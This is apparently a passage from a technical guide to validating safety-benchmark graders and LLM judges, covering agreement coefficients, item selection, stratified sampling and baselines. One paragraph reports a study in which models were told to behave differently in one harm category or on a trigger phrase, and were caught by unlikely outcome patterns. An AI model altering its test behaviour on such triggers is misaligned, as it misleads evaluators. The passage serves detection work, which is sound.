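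A partial remedy is to run a random sample of the removed items each time. If the failure rate is 2%, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure. If the rate is 0.5%, the same chance requires about 600 items, so sampling saves little when the aim is to catch very rare failures. Before a major release, it seems sensible to run all the removed items.

A filter that drops items with zero variance removes those that every model fails as well as those that every model passes. On a safety benchmark, the items that every model fails could be the most important finding, because they may reveal a harmful request that no current model refuses. They could also be harmless prompts or the result of a grading error. Someone should read them before removing them.

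Removing easy items can also weaken checks on whether a model is behaving normally during a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be extremely cautious either in their weakest category of harm or when a trigger phrase appeared. They then looked for unlikely combinations of outcomes, such as passing difficult items while failing easy ones. This caught 90% of runs with the first instruction and 97% of runs with the second, with a false-positive rate of 10%. An adaptive test avoids items far from a model's estimated ability, so it would collect fewer of the responses this check needs. The check doesn't need the full benchmark, though, since a random 100 of the 196 items gave nearly the same results in the runs the researchers repeated.

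### When one scale doesn't fit

The item statistics above mostly assume that a benchmark measures one thing. If it measures several, a good item can look faulty because it correlates weakly or negatively with the other items.

OR-Bench-Hard gives models credit for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models' abilities on it correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with their abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusal. An evaluator who combined these benchmarks and removed every item with a negative correlation could lose most of the items that test for excessive refusal, and a model that refused everything would then look better than it should.

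Across all eight benchmarks, one factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities and three factors explained 77%. A single safety scale fits poorly, though the number of factors is uncertain because some criteria indicated two. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging the benchmarks raised the rank correlation between 25 random items and the full average from 0.65 to 0.82, which was a larger improvement than any method for choosing items gave. But the reversed average measures strictness more than safety, because a model scores higher when it refuses harmless requests.

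HarmBench alone may also need more than one scale. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the outcomes and tested how well different models predicted them. The two-parameter model with one scale had a log-loss of 0.470 (lower is better), compared with 0.258 for a model with separate scales for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text.

That comparison exaggerates the advantage of separate scales. A simpler single-scale model, in which every item has the same discrimination, had a log-loss of 0.330. Since this is a special case of the two-parameter model, the latter's 0.470 probably reflects a poor fit by the software. The best single-scale model, which adds a minimum chance of passing, reached 0.322. The improvement from 0.322 to 0.258 raises the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct outcome from about 72% to 77%.

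Copyright requests account for much of the difference. Without them, the log-loss was 0.293 with one scale and 0.278 with two. Stewart and colleagues point out that reproducing protected text depends largely on what a model memorised in training, which has little to do with whether it refuses dangerous requests. An item about song lyrics might therefore have low discrimination on a general refusal scale but still be a good test of copyright compliance.

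The remedy is to calculate item statistics separately for each type of request, as Hardy and colleagues recommend for benchmarks that measure several things. This leaves fewer items per type, and estimates become less reliable when there are also few models. It may then be safer to use plain correlations within each type, rather than a statistical model with hundreds of parameters, and to have people read suspicious items before removing them.

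## Agreement coefficients that try to correct the problem

An evaluator can keep every item and replace kappa with another coefficient. Most alternatives keep kappa's formula, which compares observed agreement (p_o) with the agreement expected by chance (p_e), but calculate p_e differently.

Two sets of 1,000 responses show how much this choice matters. The first, one-sided set is the earlier example of 900 flat refusals and 100 contested responses labelled by coin toss. The second, mixed set replaces 450 of those refusals with fully compliant responses.

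| Coefficient | One-sided set | Mixed set | The 100 contested responses alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Cohen's κ | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's α | 0.47 | 0.90 | about 0 |
| Adjusted kappa | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.945 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Specific agreement on "harmful" | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Only specific agreement on the one-sided set matches its value for the contested responses alone.

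### How each coefficient defines chance

The prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa assumes that chance would produce both labels equally often. Chance agreement is then always 0.5, and

adjusted kappa = 2p_o − 1

This coefficient is 0.90 for any set with 95% agreement, so an evaluator learns nothing from it beyond the percent agreement. Gwet calls the coefficient the G-index and gives a general version in which chance agreement is 1/q for q possible labels.

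Krippendorff's α takes chance agreement from the two graders' pooled labels. It uses the probability that two labels drawn from the pool without replacement would match. Scott's π uses the same pool but draws with replacement, so p_e = p² + (1 − p)², where p is the average of the two graders' harmful rates. With two graders, n cases and no missing labels,

α = π + (1 − π)/(2n)

*Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* explains that Scott's π assumes both graders have the same underlying rate of positive labels, whereas Cohen's κ lets the rates differ. The two coefficients differ by less than 0.001 for both sets here. In the earlier example, where the graders agreed on 80% of cases but one called 10% of cases harmful and the other 30%, π is 0.38, slightly below the κ of 0.41.

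Specific agreement has no chance term. It is the share of harmful verdicts that the other grader matched, or 2a/(2a + b + c) in the earlier notation. Kappa approaches this value as correctly labelled refusals accumulate. The formula leaves out refusals that both graders call safe, but it counts fully compliant responses that both call harmful, so specific agreement rises to 0.95 on the mixed set. The level expected by chance also isn't fixed at 0.50, because it depends on how often the graders flag responses. Two graders who each flag contested responses at random 90% of the time would have a specific agreement of 0.90 on them.

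For AC1, chance agreement with two labels is

p_e = 2p(1 − p)

This equals one minus the chance agreement in Scott's π. On the one-sided set, chance agreement is 0.905 for π and 0.095 for AC1, so the two coefficients make opposite corrections. With w for the share of easy cases and k for the kappa on the contested ones, as before, AC1 for a one-sided set is

AC1 = 1 − (1 − w)(1 − k)/(1 + w²)

AC1 therefore approaches 1 as the share of refusals grows, however much the graders disagree on contested responses. When 90% of responses are refusals, raising k from 0 to 0.6 increases AC1 only from 0.945 to 0.978, while κ increases by 0.32. AC1 would still be 0.89 if the graders disagreed on every contested response.

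AC1 does not fall as kappa does when one label is rare. However, it is higher for the one-sided set than for the mixed set, even though the graders' labels on the contested responses are unrelated in both.

### The case for AC1

Gwet argues that two graders can agree by chance only if at least one of them guesses, and that graders guess on only some cases. Kappa's chance term is calculated as if every label could be a guess. For the one-sided set, this gives a chance agreement of 90.5%, which is hard to believe when both graders can plainly recognise a refusal.

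Gwet instead multiplies the probability that someone guesses by the probability that the graders then agree, which is one half if a guess is equally likely to land on either label. The first probability has to be approximated because the label counts don't show which labels were guesses. Gwet uses 4p(1 − p), the variance of the labels divided by its maximum. The reasoning is that when nearly every case truly has the same label, guessing would push the labels towards an even split, so lopsided labels suggest little guessing.

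The approximation estimates that 19% of cases in the one-sided set involve a guess, while the true share is 10%. For the mixed set it estimates 100%, because guessing and obvious cases of both kinds can produce the same even split of labels.

Gwet tested AC1 in simulations where 95% of cases had the same true label and each rater guessed on 5% of cases. On average, AC1 was within 1% of the true reliability, while κ was 32–39% too low. When one rater guessed on 20% of cases, AC1 was about 1–2% too low and κ was 56–60% too low. With 100 cases per sample, the standard deviation between samples was about 0.03 for AC1 and 0.16 for κ.

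AC1 has an advantage over κ when mistakes are rare and scattered. For the two graders who each mislabel 2% of refusals, κ fell to 0.26 once 98% of the cases were easy. AC1 is 0.96 for the same data, which better describes how dependable the labels are as a whole.

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to find and classify descriptions of AI harms in 5.7 million Reddit posts, and two researchers checked samples of its output. The paper uses such a coefficient because most of the output was correct, which made the researchers' verdicts lopsided.

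| What the researchers checked | Cases | Agreement | κ | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who the harm affects | 14 | 85.7% | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| The author's objective | 12 | 75.0% | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| How severe the author considers the harm | 8 | 87.5% | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Whether the summary is factual | 100 | 92.0% | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| Whether the summary is complete | 100 | 93.0% | 0.19 | 0.92 |

Rowe and colleagues attribute the low κ values to the prevalence paradox and conclude from AC1 and percent agreement that reliability was consistently strong. In the three rows where κ is 0, one researcher gave every case the same verdict. That forces κ to 0, as it did on RewardBench, so these zeros aren't evidence that the two researchers were guessing.

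### Objections to AC1

Rowe and colleagues published enough statistics to reconstruct the counts for the two larger samples. One researcher judged three summaries incomplete and the other judged six, but they agreed on only one. For factual errors, one flagged five summaries and the other seven, with two in common. Specific agreement on the faulty summaries is therefore 22% for completeness and 33% for factuality. The AC1 values above 0.9 reflect agreement on the many good summaries and don't show that either researcher could reliably find a faulty one, though there were too few faulty summaries to conclude that they couldn't.

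Gwet's illustration of the paradox has the same feature. Two raters classify 125 people as positive or negative and agree on 94.4% of them. Scott's π is −0.03, which Gwet considers contrary to intuition, and AC1 is 0.94. But one rater called two people negative, the other called five negative, and no one was in both groups. If the labels were "harmful" and "harmless" instead of "negative" and "positive", the same data would show two graders who never agreed that a response was harmful.

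In these examples, AC1 accurately estimates what it is designed to measure. Gwet defines true reliability by removing all chance agreements and taking the share of the remaining cases that both graders labelled with certainty. On the one-sided set, 50 of the 950 agreements are chance matches, so the true value is 900/950, or 0.947, and AC1 is 0.945. But almost all of the cases behind that value are easy, so an accurate estimate does not help an evaluator who wants to know about the contested ones.

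*High Agreement and High Prevalence* also objects that AC1's chance term can't exceed 0.5, even if some raters classify completely at random. Suppose two graders ignore the responses and each says "safe" at random 95% of the time. They agree on 90.5% of responses, κ is 0, and AC1 is 0.895. Gwet's model treats a guess as equally likely to be "safe" or "unsafe", so it counts a habit of saying "safe" as knowledge. This would inflate AC1 for a language-model judge that calls nearly everything safe.

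Readers may also misjudge AC1 by applying the usual verbal scale for kappa, on which 0.41–0.60 is "moderate" and above 0.80 is "almost perfect". Agreement on the one-sided set would be moderate by kappa and almost perfect by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the two coefficients' values are not comparable, so the scale is inappropriate for AC1.

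### Models with easy and hard cases

Some statisticians have modelled the mixture of easy and hard cases directly. In Aickin's 1990 model, both graders give an easy case the same label, but on a hard case each picks a label independently, with their own probability for each label. His coefficient, also called α but different from Krippendorff's, estimates the share of easy cases. To make this estimate possible with two graders, Aickin assumes that their probabilities on hard cases determine the proportion of each label among easy ones. If both graders call hard cases harmful with probability q, the harmful share of the easy cases must be q²/(q² + (1 − q)²).

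That assumption holds for the mixed set, and Aickin's coefficient is 0.90, the true share of easy cases. It doesn't hold for the one-sided set, where graders call half of the hard cases harmful but none of the easy ones. The model still fits the counts perfectly, but it estimates the share of easy cases at 79% and the harmful rate on hard cases at 14%.

Gwet's model differs in assuming that guesses can fall on any case and that one grader may guess where the other is certain. It therefore describes scattered lapses better than it describes a group of responses that every grader finds difficult.

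Researchers often use the cases that annotators agree on as a trusted test set. In a 2009 paper on annotated language data, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman estimated what share of these cases are hard ones whose labels match by coincidence. In the one-sided set, such coincidences account for only 5% of all agreements but all 25 of the responses that both graders call harmful. If a team used those 25 as confirmed examples of harm, every label in its test set would be noise.

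Two graders' labels alone aren't enough to determine this. A two-by-two table has three independent counts, but the easy-and-hard model has four unknowns: the share of easy cases, the harmful share among them, and each grader's harmful rate on the contested cases. Assuming both graders have the same rate removes one unknown, but it also makes two of the counts equal, which leaves three unknowns and only two independent counts. All of the following combinations fit the one-sided counts exactly.

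| Harmful rate on contested cases | Easy cases | Contested cases | Joint harmful verdicts due to coincidence | Expected harmful verdicts from all three, with a third similar grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (how the set was built) | 900 | 100 | 25 of 25 | 12 or 13 |
| 20% | 844 | 156 | 6 of 25 | 20 |
| 14% (Aickin's solution) | 794 | 206 | 4 of 25 | 21 |
| 5% | 474 | 526 | 1 of 25 | 24 |

In the last row, the share of easy cases equals κ. So κ can estimate that share if easy and contested cases receive the harmful label equally often. Without an assumption like this, the share could be anything from about 2% to 90%.

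Adding a third grader makes the problem solvable in principle, because the counts for three graders provide seven independent numbers for five unknowns. As the table shows, the number of responses that all three call harmful would distinguish the coin-tossers from the other possibilities. This works only if the graders err independently on contested cases, and language models often don't.

### Comparing coefficients with a known reliability

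Studies of real labels usually can't show which coefficient is closest to the truth. For example, *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) applied both coefficients to diagnoses of personality disorder in 67 patients, but had only the clinicians' own ratings to work from.

*Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by using a task with correct answers. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The difference between the two longest bars, which ranged from one to eight pixels, determined the difficulty. The researchers built 384 rating sessions of 100 pairs each from 9,950 pairs of judgments, varying the difficulty, the number of possible answers and how unevenly the correct answers were distributed.

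They assumed that people who couldn't tell the two longest bars apart guessed between them. Two guessers would agree on the wrong bar as often as on the right one, so chance agreement should be twice the share of pairs that agreed on a wrong answer. They subtracted this from total agreement to get what they call the true reliability.

| Coefficient | Variation in true reliability explained | Average error | Average value with two possible answers (true value 0.54) |
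|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 84% | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| AC1 | 72% | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Adjusted kappa | 69% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Cohen's κ | 31% | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Krippendorff's α | 31% | 0.32 | 0.23 |

The experiment confirmed that kappa is sensitive to lopsided labels. When the correct answers went from an even split to 99 to 1, average κ fell from 0.37 to 0.04, while the true reliability stayed at about 0.55. The adjusted kappa was instead sensitive to the number of possible answers. It rose from 0.40 with two answers to 0.64 with eight, although the true reliability rose only from 0.54 to 0.58. A safety team could raise this coefficient by adding labels that graders rarely use.

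None of the coefficients' chance estimates tracked difficulty accurately. From the easiest bars to the hardest, actual chance agreement rose from 2% to 38%, but AC1's estimate rose only from 15% to 19%, and kappa's fell from 63% to 51%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a better coefficient would estimate chance agreement from the difficulty of the task.

The paper's ranking of the coefficients depends partly on its definition of true reliability, which is percent agreement minus chance agreement. Kappa and AC1 also divide that difference by one minus chance agreement. With the paper's average figures, even a coefficient that used the correct chance agreement would therefore give 0.64 instead of 0.555. One passage describes this effect as an underestimate, but the paper's formula gives an overestimate. The definition also favors percent agreement, which differs from the true value only by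 a quantity that is usually small.

More importantly for safety benchmarks, every session had a single level of difficulty, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a data set contains 900 obvious cases and 100 contested ones. If half of the chance matches were wrong, true reliability as the study defines it would equal the share of easy cases, 0.90, in both the one-sided and the mixed set. The study gives good grounds for distrusting κ as a measure of overall reliability when labels are lopsided, but it doesn't support using percent agreement or AC1 to judge performance on contested responses.

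### Grader severity and case difficulty

With enough graders or repeated ratings, an evaluator can use item response theory to study the graders as well as the models being tested. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, have a judge score the same material with an original prompt and three slightly altered versions: one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. Their model gives the probability that response j receives a score of at least k under prompt p:

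P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_p(θ_j − β_pk)))

Here θ_j is the quality of the response as the judge perceives it, α_p is how sharply the prompt separates better responses from worse ones, and β_pk is the quality above which a score of k or more is more likely than not. All four prompts share the same θ_j, so any effect of their wording on the scores appears in α_p and β_pk.

Choi and colleagues check the judge's consistency before comparing it with people. One requirement is that the spread of θ among responses with the same score differs little between prompts, with a coefficient of variation below 0.1. The other is a marginal reliability above 0.7, defined as

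Var(θ̂) / (Var(θ̂) + average error variance)

where θ̂ is the estimated quality. Like kappa in Kraemer's model, this ratio depends on how much the cases differ. Suppose the error variance is always 0.25. A set of contested responses whose estimates also have a variance of 0.25 has a reliability of 0.5 and fails. If obvious responses raise the variance to 1, reliability is 0.8 and the judge passes, although it measures each response no more precisely.

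If a judge passes, the framework compares the range and distribution of its quality estimates with those of people. It measures the difference with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift that would turn one distribution into the other. This can reveal that a judge uses a narrower range than people do. But the distance doesn't depend on which response received which estimate, so a judge could rank the responses in a completely different order from people and still have a distance of zero. An evaluator would still need a statistic that compares verdicts on the same responses.

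Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, tested whether people and language models find the same cases hard to judge. They used SummEval, where eight people had rated 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. Seventeen open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters rated the same summaries. The researchers fitted a many-facet Rasch model to each group:

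log [P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = θ_i − ρ_r − δ_d − τ_c

The terms are the quality of summary i, the severity of rater r, the strictness of dimension d, and the difficulty of moving from score c to the next one. Suppose one rater is equally likely to give a summary a 3 or a 4. A rater who is one unit more severe, choosing between the same two scores, would give the 4 27% of the time. The model can therefore account for a consistently strict judge, while most agreement coefficients would count that judge's low scores as disagreement.

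The fitted model predicts a score for every rating. Cong and colleagues define the residual hardness of a summary on one dimension as the average distance between the actual and predicted scores.

| Raters compared | Rank correlation for quality | Rank correlation for residual hardness |
|---|---|---|
| All people and all 17 models | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| All people and the seven largest models | 0.41 | 0.04 |
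| Three experts and the seven largest models | 0.69 | 0.09 |

People and models agreed moderately on which summaries were good, but hardly at all on which ratings were hard. Consistency with the source was harder for models to rate, with 75% of cases above their overall median hardness, compared with 51% for people. Coherence was harder for people, with 57% of cases above their median, compared with 35% for models.

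Noise probably exaggerates the contrast between quality and hardness. A human-based estimate of a summary's quality uses up to 32 ratings, while the hardness of one dimension uses eight. When Cong and colleagues averaged hardness over all four dimensions, its correlation between people and models rose to 0.18, still well below the 0.37 for quality. Comparing hardness estimates from two halves of the human raters would help show how much noise limits this correlation, since two noisy measures can't correlate strongly.

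Residual hardness also differs from disagreement. The statistical model gives each summary a single quality for all four dimensions. If a summary reads well but contradicts its source, every rater might give it a 1 for consistency where the model predicts a 4, and the case would count as hard despite the unanimous verdict. Among human raters, hardness followed disagreement closely, with correlations of −0.83 to −0.87 between hardness and a measure of agreement that gives credit for near misses. Among model raters, the correlations were only −0.37 to −0.62, so some of their hard cases may be ones where they agree with one another but depart from the predicted score. Cong and colleagues therefore treat residual hardness as a diagnostic rather than a measure of a case's true difficulty.

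Even so, human disagreement on these summaries would be a poor guide to which ratings are hard for the models. If difficulty for people and difficulty for models were unrelated, about a quarter of the 6,400 combinations of summary and dimension would be easy for people and hard for models. The actual share was 23%. Cong and colleagues tried to predict these cases from features such as the text's length, wording and number of digits. Their classifier ranked a random case of this kind above a random other case 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is too weak to decide on its own which ratings a person should check.

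## Sampling and reporting agreement by difficulty

An evaluator can measure more precisely how well a grader handles contested cases by labeling more of them. Suppose a benchmark run produces 9,000 flat refusals and 1,000 contested responses, and the evaluator can collect 400 human labels. A random sample would contain about 40 contested responses. If the grader and the human agree on half of these, the standard error is √(0.25/40), or about 0.08, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 35% to 65%. If the evaluator instead labels 100 refusals and 300 contested responses, the standard error falls to √(0.25/300), or about 0.03, and the interval narrows to about 44–56%.

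This is stratified sampling. The evaluator divides the responses into groups (strata) in advance and samples at random within each, at different rates.

### Weighting the strata back together

Suppose the 400 labels give the results below. Each labelled refusal represents 90 responses and each labelled contested response represents 3.3. The last column uses these weights.

| | 100 refusals | 300 contested | Estimate for all 10,000 |
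|---|---|---|---|
| Both say harmful | 0 | 110 | 367 |
| Only the grader says harmful | 1 | 50 | 257 |
| Only the human says harmful | 0 | 40 | 133 |
| Both say safe | 99 | 100 | 9,243 |
| Agreement | 99% | 70% | 96.1% |
| κ | 0 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

Overall agreement is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 70%, or 96.1%. Pooling the 400 labels without weights would give 309/400, or 77%, which is not the agreement rate for either the benchmark or the contested cases.

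At 96.1% agreement, the grader should make about 390 errors per 10,000 responses in use if the mix stays the same. The 70% indicates how well it judges hard cases. An evaluator who has the agreement rate for each stratum can also predict overall agreement for a different mix. If a new jailbreak made 40% of responses contested, and these were no harder than the current contested responses, agreement would fall to about 87%.

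Oversampling contested cases here leaves the overall figure about as precise as a random sample of 400 would, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. A split of about 265 refusals and 135 contested responses would estimate the overall figure most precisely, with a standard error of 0.7 points.

The estimate of false alarms is much less precise. The one refusal that the grader wrongly flagged represents 90 of the estimated 257 false alarms. With one error in 100 labelled refusals, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 0.03% to 5.4%, or 2 to 490 wrongly flagged refusals. Refusals are quick to label, so labelling several hundred more may be worthwhile.

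Labelling none of the refusals would be worse, because with 70% agreement on the contested tenth, overall agreement could be anywhere between 7% and 97%. If labellers disagreed on none of 100 randomly chosen refusals, the disagreement rate among all refusals would be below about 3% with 95% confidence, and overall agreement would be at least 94%, treating the 70% as exact.

*GuidedBench* randomly sampled 700 cases to get a margin of error of five percentage points at 99% confidence. That margin applies to all the cases together. For the 46 cases on which its two experts seem to have disagreed, the same calculation gives a margin of about 19 points.

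*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) also varies the rate of human review between strata, with fewer reviews where the language model predicts human ratings well. This saves the most reviews when the model's accuracy differs greatly between strata and uniform sampling would put many reviews in the well-predicted stratum. The design aims for a precise overall estimate with as few reviews as possible, so an evaluator interested in the contested cases should set a separate minimum number of reviews for them.

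Some of the budget should go to second human labels. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, one expert labelled 320 responses and a second expert labelled 100 of them. On the outcome of the disputed claim, κ was 0.52 between the judge and the first expert and 0.54 between the two experts. The judge's 0.52 would look poor on its own, but the similar figure for the two experts suggests that the coding distinction itself is difficult.

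### Defining the strata

The worked example assumes that someone can separate refusals from contested responses before any human labels them. The verdicts of the grader being tested are a poor way to do this, because that grader then gives only one label within each stratum, so κ can't be above 0 in either. Agreement in the "harmful" stratum is then the grader's precision, which doesn't show whether the cases were difficult.

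*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) spreads its human labels evenly across its judges' output levels, which keeps common labels from dominating the statistics. The paper states that its figures describe the validation sample rather than average agreement on the raw output. Weighting the agreement at each level by that level's share of the raw output would recover the average.

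A judge's confidence is another possible basis. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sorts responses by the judge's confidence into groups of equal size and, in one version, allocates labels in proportion to group size. In the example above, ten such groups would get 40 labels each. Even if the least confident group contained exactly the 1,000 contested responses, it would get no more labels than in a random sample. Responses that the judge confidently got wrong would also be treated as easy.

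Strata based on response type, such as refusal, partial answer or full compliance, are easier to interpret. A phrase search can sort the responses with little effort, but it will misclassify an answer that opens with an apology and then complies. If 20 of the 1,000 contested responses end up among the refusals, a sample of 100 refusals will probably contain none of them. If one does appear, the evaluator can report it as contested but should keep its original weight of about 90, because the weight depends on the response's chance of selection.

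A separate classifier may sort responses better than a phrase search, but if it shares a base model or training data with the grader, it may also make the same mistakes. Five of the six graders that Mu compared used the same underlying model, so none of those five would provide independent evidence of which responses are hard for the others.

Disagreement among other graders identifies many contested cases, but it misses shared errors. All nine of Kohli's judges gave the same wrong label on 29 of 1,000 items, and sorting by disagreement would put those items in the easiest stratum. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares 42 judges with about 87,600 human labels on material in Indian languages, and its subtitle is "Why Inter-LLM Consensus Is Not Human Alignment". Evaluators who use disagreement to sort items by difficulty therefore need to label a random sample of the unanimous cases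 too.

*Metric Match* (2026) uses scores from an ensemble of other models to choose which texts people annotate. If such a rule always picks the same texts, the remaining texts have no chance of selection, and no weighting can make the sample represent them. Including some texts at random would solve this.

Strata can be based on features known before the run, such as the prompt's category or the model that answered, instead of on the graders' verdicts. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) forms strata from the platform or year of a text and records each text's inclusion probability, which is the number of texts sampled from its stratum divided by the stratum's size. In one data set it takes at least two labels per stratum, the minimum for estimating variation within a stratum. Categories like these may be only weakly related to difficulty, though, because one category can contain both flat refusals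 and partial answers.

Imperfect strata make the weighted overall figure less precise and change what the "contested" figure means, but they do not bias the overall figure as long as every response had a known, non-zero chance of selection. Evaluators should therefore publish the sorting rule and the size of each stratum with the results.

### Comparing a grader with a refusal detector

A trivial baseline shows how much of a grader's agreement comes from recognising refusals. The baseline is a detector that calls every refusal safe and every other response harmful. In the worked example, humans call half of the contested responses harmful, so the detector gets the following results.

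| | Agreement, all | κ, all | Agreement, contested | κ, contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal detector | 95.0% | 0.64 | 50% | 0 |
| Real grader | 96.1% | 0.63 | 70% | 0.40 |

The detector has a slightly higher overall κ than the real grader, although it can't distinguish one contested response from another. The real grader's κ is lower because it wrongly flags an estimated 1% of refusals. Calling every response safe would also give 95% agreement, but with a κ of 0.

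One way to report the comparison is as the net share of the baseline's errors that the grader removes. If A is the grader's agreement and B is the baseline's, this is

(A − B) / (1 − B)

For the real grader it is 1.1/5, or 22%. If neither the grader nor the baseline made mistakes on refusals, the share of refusals would cancel out of the formula, and the value for all responses would equal the value for the contested ones, which is 40% in this example. A lower overall value means that the grader makes mistakes on refusals that the baseline avoids.

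On the 300 examples in *JailbreakBench*, the HarmBench classifier agreed with the labels 78.3% of the time and phrase matching agreed 56% of the time. By this formula, the classifier removes about half of phrase matching's errors. But phrase matching may not have been the strongest trivial rule, since always giving the more common of two labels is right at least 50% of the time. A validation should report the best of several trivial rules, including one that always gives the same verdict.

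### Baselines that see only part of the input

Machine translation researchers have used similar baselines to test their own evaluation methods. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, trained "sentinel" metrics to predict human quality scores from incomplete information. One uses only the translation. Another uses only the source text, so it can't measure how good a translation is, but it can learn that long or complicated sentences tend to be translated badly.

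They added the sentinels to the 2023 Conference on Machine Translation's comparison of metrics. The table ranks the metrics for Chinese–English by their Pearson correlation with human scores. Metrics that don't differ significantly share a rank.

| Metric | All translations pooled | Within each source text |
|---|---|---|
| Translation-only sentinel | 3 | 11 |
| Source-only sentinel | 4 | 14 (last) |
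| GEMBA-MQM (uses GPT-4) | 7 | 1 |
| COMET | 9 | 4 |
| BLEU | 19 | 11 |

When the researchers pooled all translations, a metric computed without the translation ranked above GEMBA-MQM and COMET. It ranked last when they compared only translations of the same source text, because it gives all of those translations the same score.

Some of the leading metrics may rely on the same cues. XCOMET-Ensemble, one of the top metrics in the pooled ranking, correlated at 0.75 with the source-only sentinel and at 0.65 with the human scores. Perrella and colleagues note that similar architectures and training data probably contribute to the correlation with the sentinel, so it doesn't prove that XCOMET-Ensemble ignores translation quality.

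The safety equivalent would be a grader that reads the prompt but not the response. If 90% of the responses to one group of prompts are harmful, and 10% of the responses to an equally large group are, it can be right 90% of the time with a κ of 0.80. A prompt-only grader can't tell apart responses to the same prompt, so comparing those responses would expose the problem, though a refusal detector wouldn't.

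Prompts often have few responses to compare, which makes a separate correlation for each prompt unstable or undefined. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) proposes taking the difference between each pair of scores for the same source text, then calculating one Pearson correlation over all these differences. On English–German data from 2024, the source-only sentinel had a correlation of 0.26 when all translations were pooled, higher than several real metrics, but 0 under the new method.

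Prompts that every model refuses have no effect on this statistic, which is useful for safety data. When both graders score two refusals 0, the difference is 0 for each grader, so the pair adds nothing to the correlation's numerator or denominator. Pairs of a refusal and a contested response still count, so the statistic can remain inflated on prompts that only some models refuse. Dilanni and Deutsch also found the statistic sensitive to a single extreme score.

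Their results include a baseline for pairwise accuracy with credit for ties. The source-only sentinel scores every pair it compares as a tie and is right on 42.9% of them, because the human scores tie that often. BLEU gets 43.1%, which readers might overrate if they didn't know it was only 0.2 points above the sentinel. The best metric gets 54.2%.

The sentinels can also help define strata. Hugging Face's *Translation Difficulty Estimators* includes a sentinel that predicts how hard a text is to translate from the source alone. It scores "Please sign the form." at 0.56 and a sentence full of idioms at −0.08, where higher means easier. A similar model for safety could predict from the prompt which responses will be hard to grade, without using the grader's verdict, but it would give a refusal and a partial answer to the same prompt the same score.

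### Resampling whole prompts

The standard errors so far assume that each label is independent. But several models may answer the same prompt, and a grader that misunderstands it may misjudge all the answers. Survey statisticians describe the loss of information with a design effect, which *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) traces to Kish's work in 1965. With m responses per prompt and a correlation r between errors on the same prompt, it is

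1 + (m − 1)r

The effective sample size is the number of labels divided by the design effect. Kohli used this formula to count independent judges.

Suppose the 300 contested responses come from 60 prompts, five from each, and r is 0.3. The design effect is 2.2, so the 300 labels give about as much precision as 136 independent ones. The standard error for 70% agreement rises from 2.6 to 3.9 percentage points. Drawing the 300 responses from 300 different prompts would avoid this loss without any extra labelling.

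*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* is a more extreme case. Its 859 labelled responses come from only 15 seed prompts, or about 57 per prompt, although the benchmark uses 264 seed prompts. Even if the correlation between labels from the same seed prompt were 0.1, the 859 labels would provide only as much information as about 130 independent ones.

The bootstrap can account for this without an estimate of r. For 60 prompts, the evaluator draws 60 at random with replacement, includes all of a prompt's labelled responses each time it is drawn, and recalculates the statistic. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting values is the 95% confidence interval. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend resampling whole items because resampling single decisions understates the uncertainty when errors within an item are correlated.

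In a stratified sample, one prompt may have produced both refusals and contested responses. The evaluator should then keep that prompt's responses together when resampling prompts for the bootstrap, and rescale the weights in each resample to match the known stratum sizes. With as few as 15 prompts, the bootstrap is unreliable and its intervals are often too narrow.

### The survey of 24 papers and its checklist

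Rao and Callison-Burch reviewed how 24 papers on language-model evaluators report agreement. They classified 11 as mainly using graded scores, seven as using pairwise comparisons, three binary verdicts, two ensembles and one multi-class judgments. The statistic generally depended on the type of judgment. Papers with graded scores often reported several correlations, while those with binary or pairwise verdicts used accuracy, agreement or win rates. Papers differed in how they handled ties, refusals to judge and invalid outputs, and almost never presented this as a deliberate choice.

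The survey offers little evidence that researchers often report redundant correlations for binary labels, which is the paper's main mathematical concern. Its table contains no clear case, and the papers that report several correlations mostly used graded scores, for which the correlations can differ. None of the 24 papers is about a dedicated jailbreak grader, and the survey did not record whether papers reported agreement by difficulty.

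The resulting checklist has eleven practices. Those most relevant to easy and contested cases are as follows.

| Practice | What it reveals about difficulty |
|---|---|
| Report the confusion matrix | Shows the balance of labels and types of error, but not which cases were easy |
| Report κ with accuracy | Corrects for chance agreement, not for difficulty |
| State the level of aggregation | Can separate easy criteria from hard ones |
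| Mark constant criteria as not available, with counts | Stops undefined results from disappearing |
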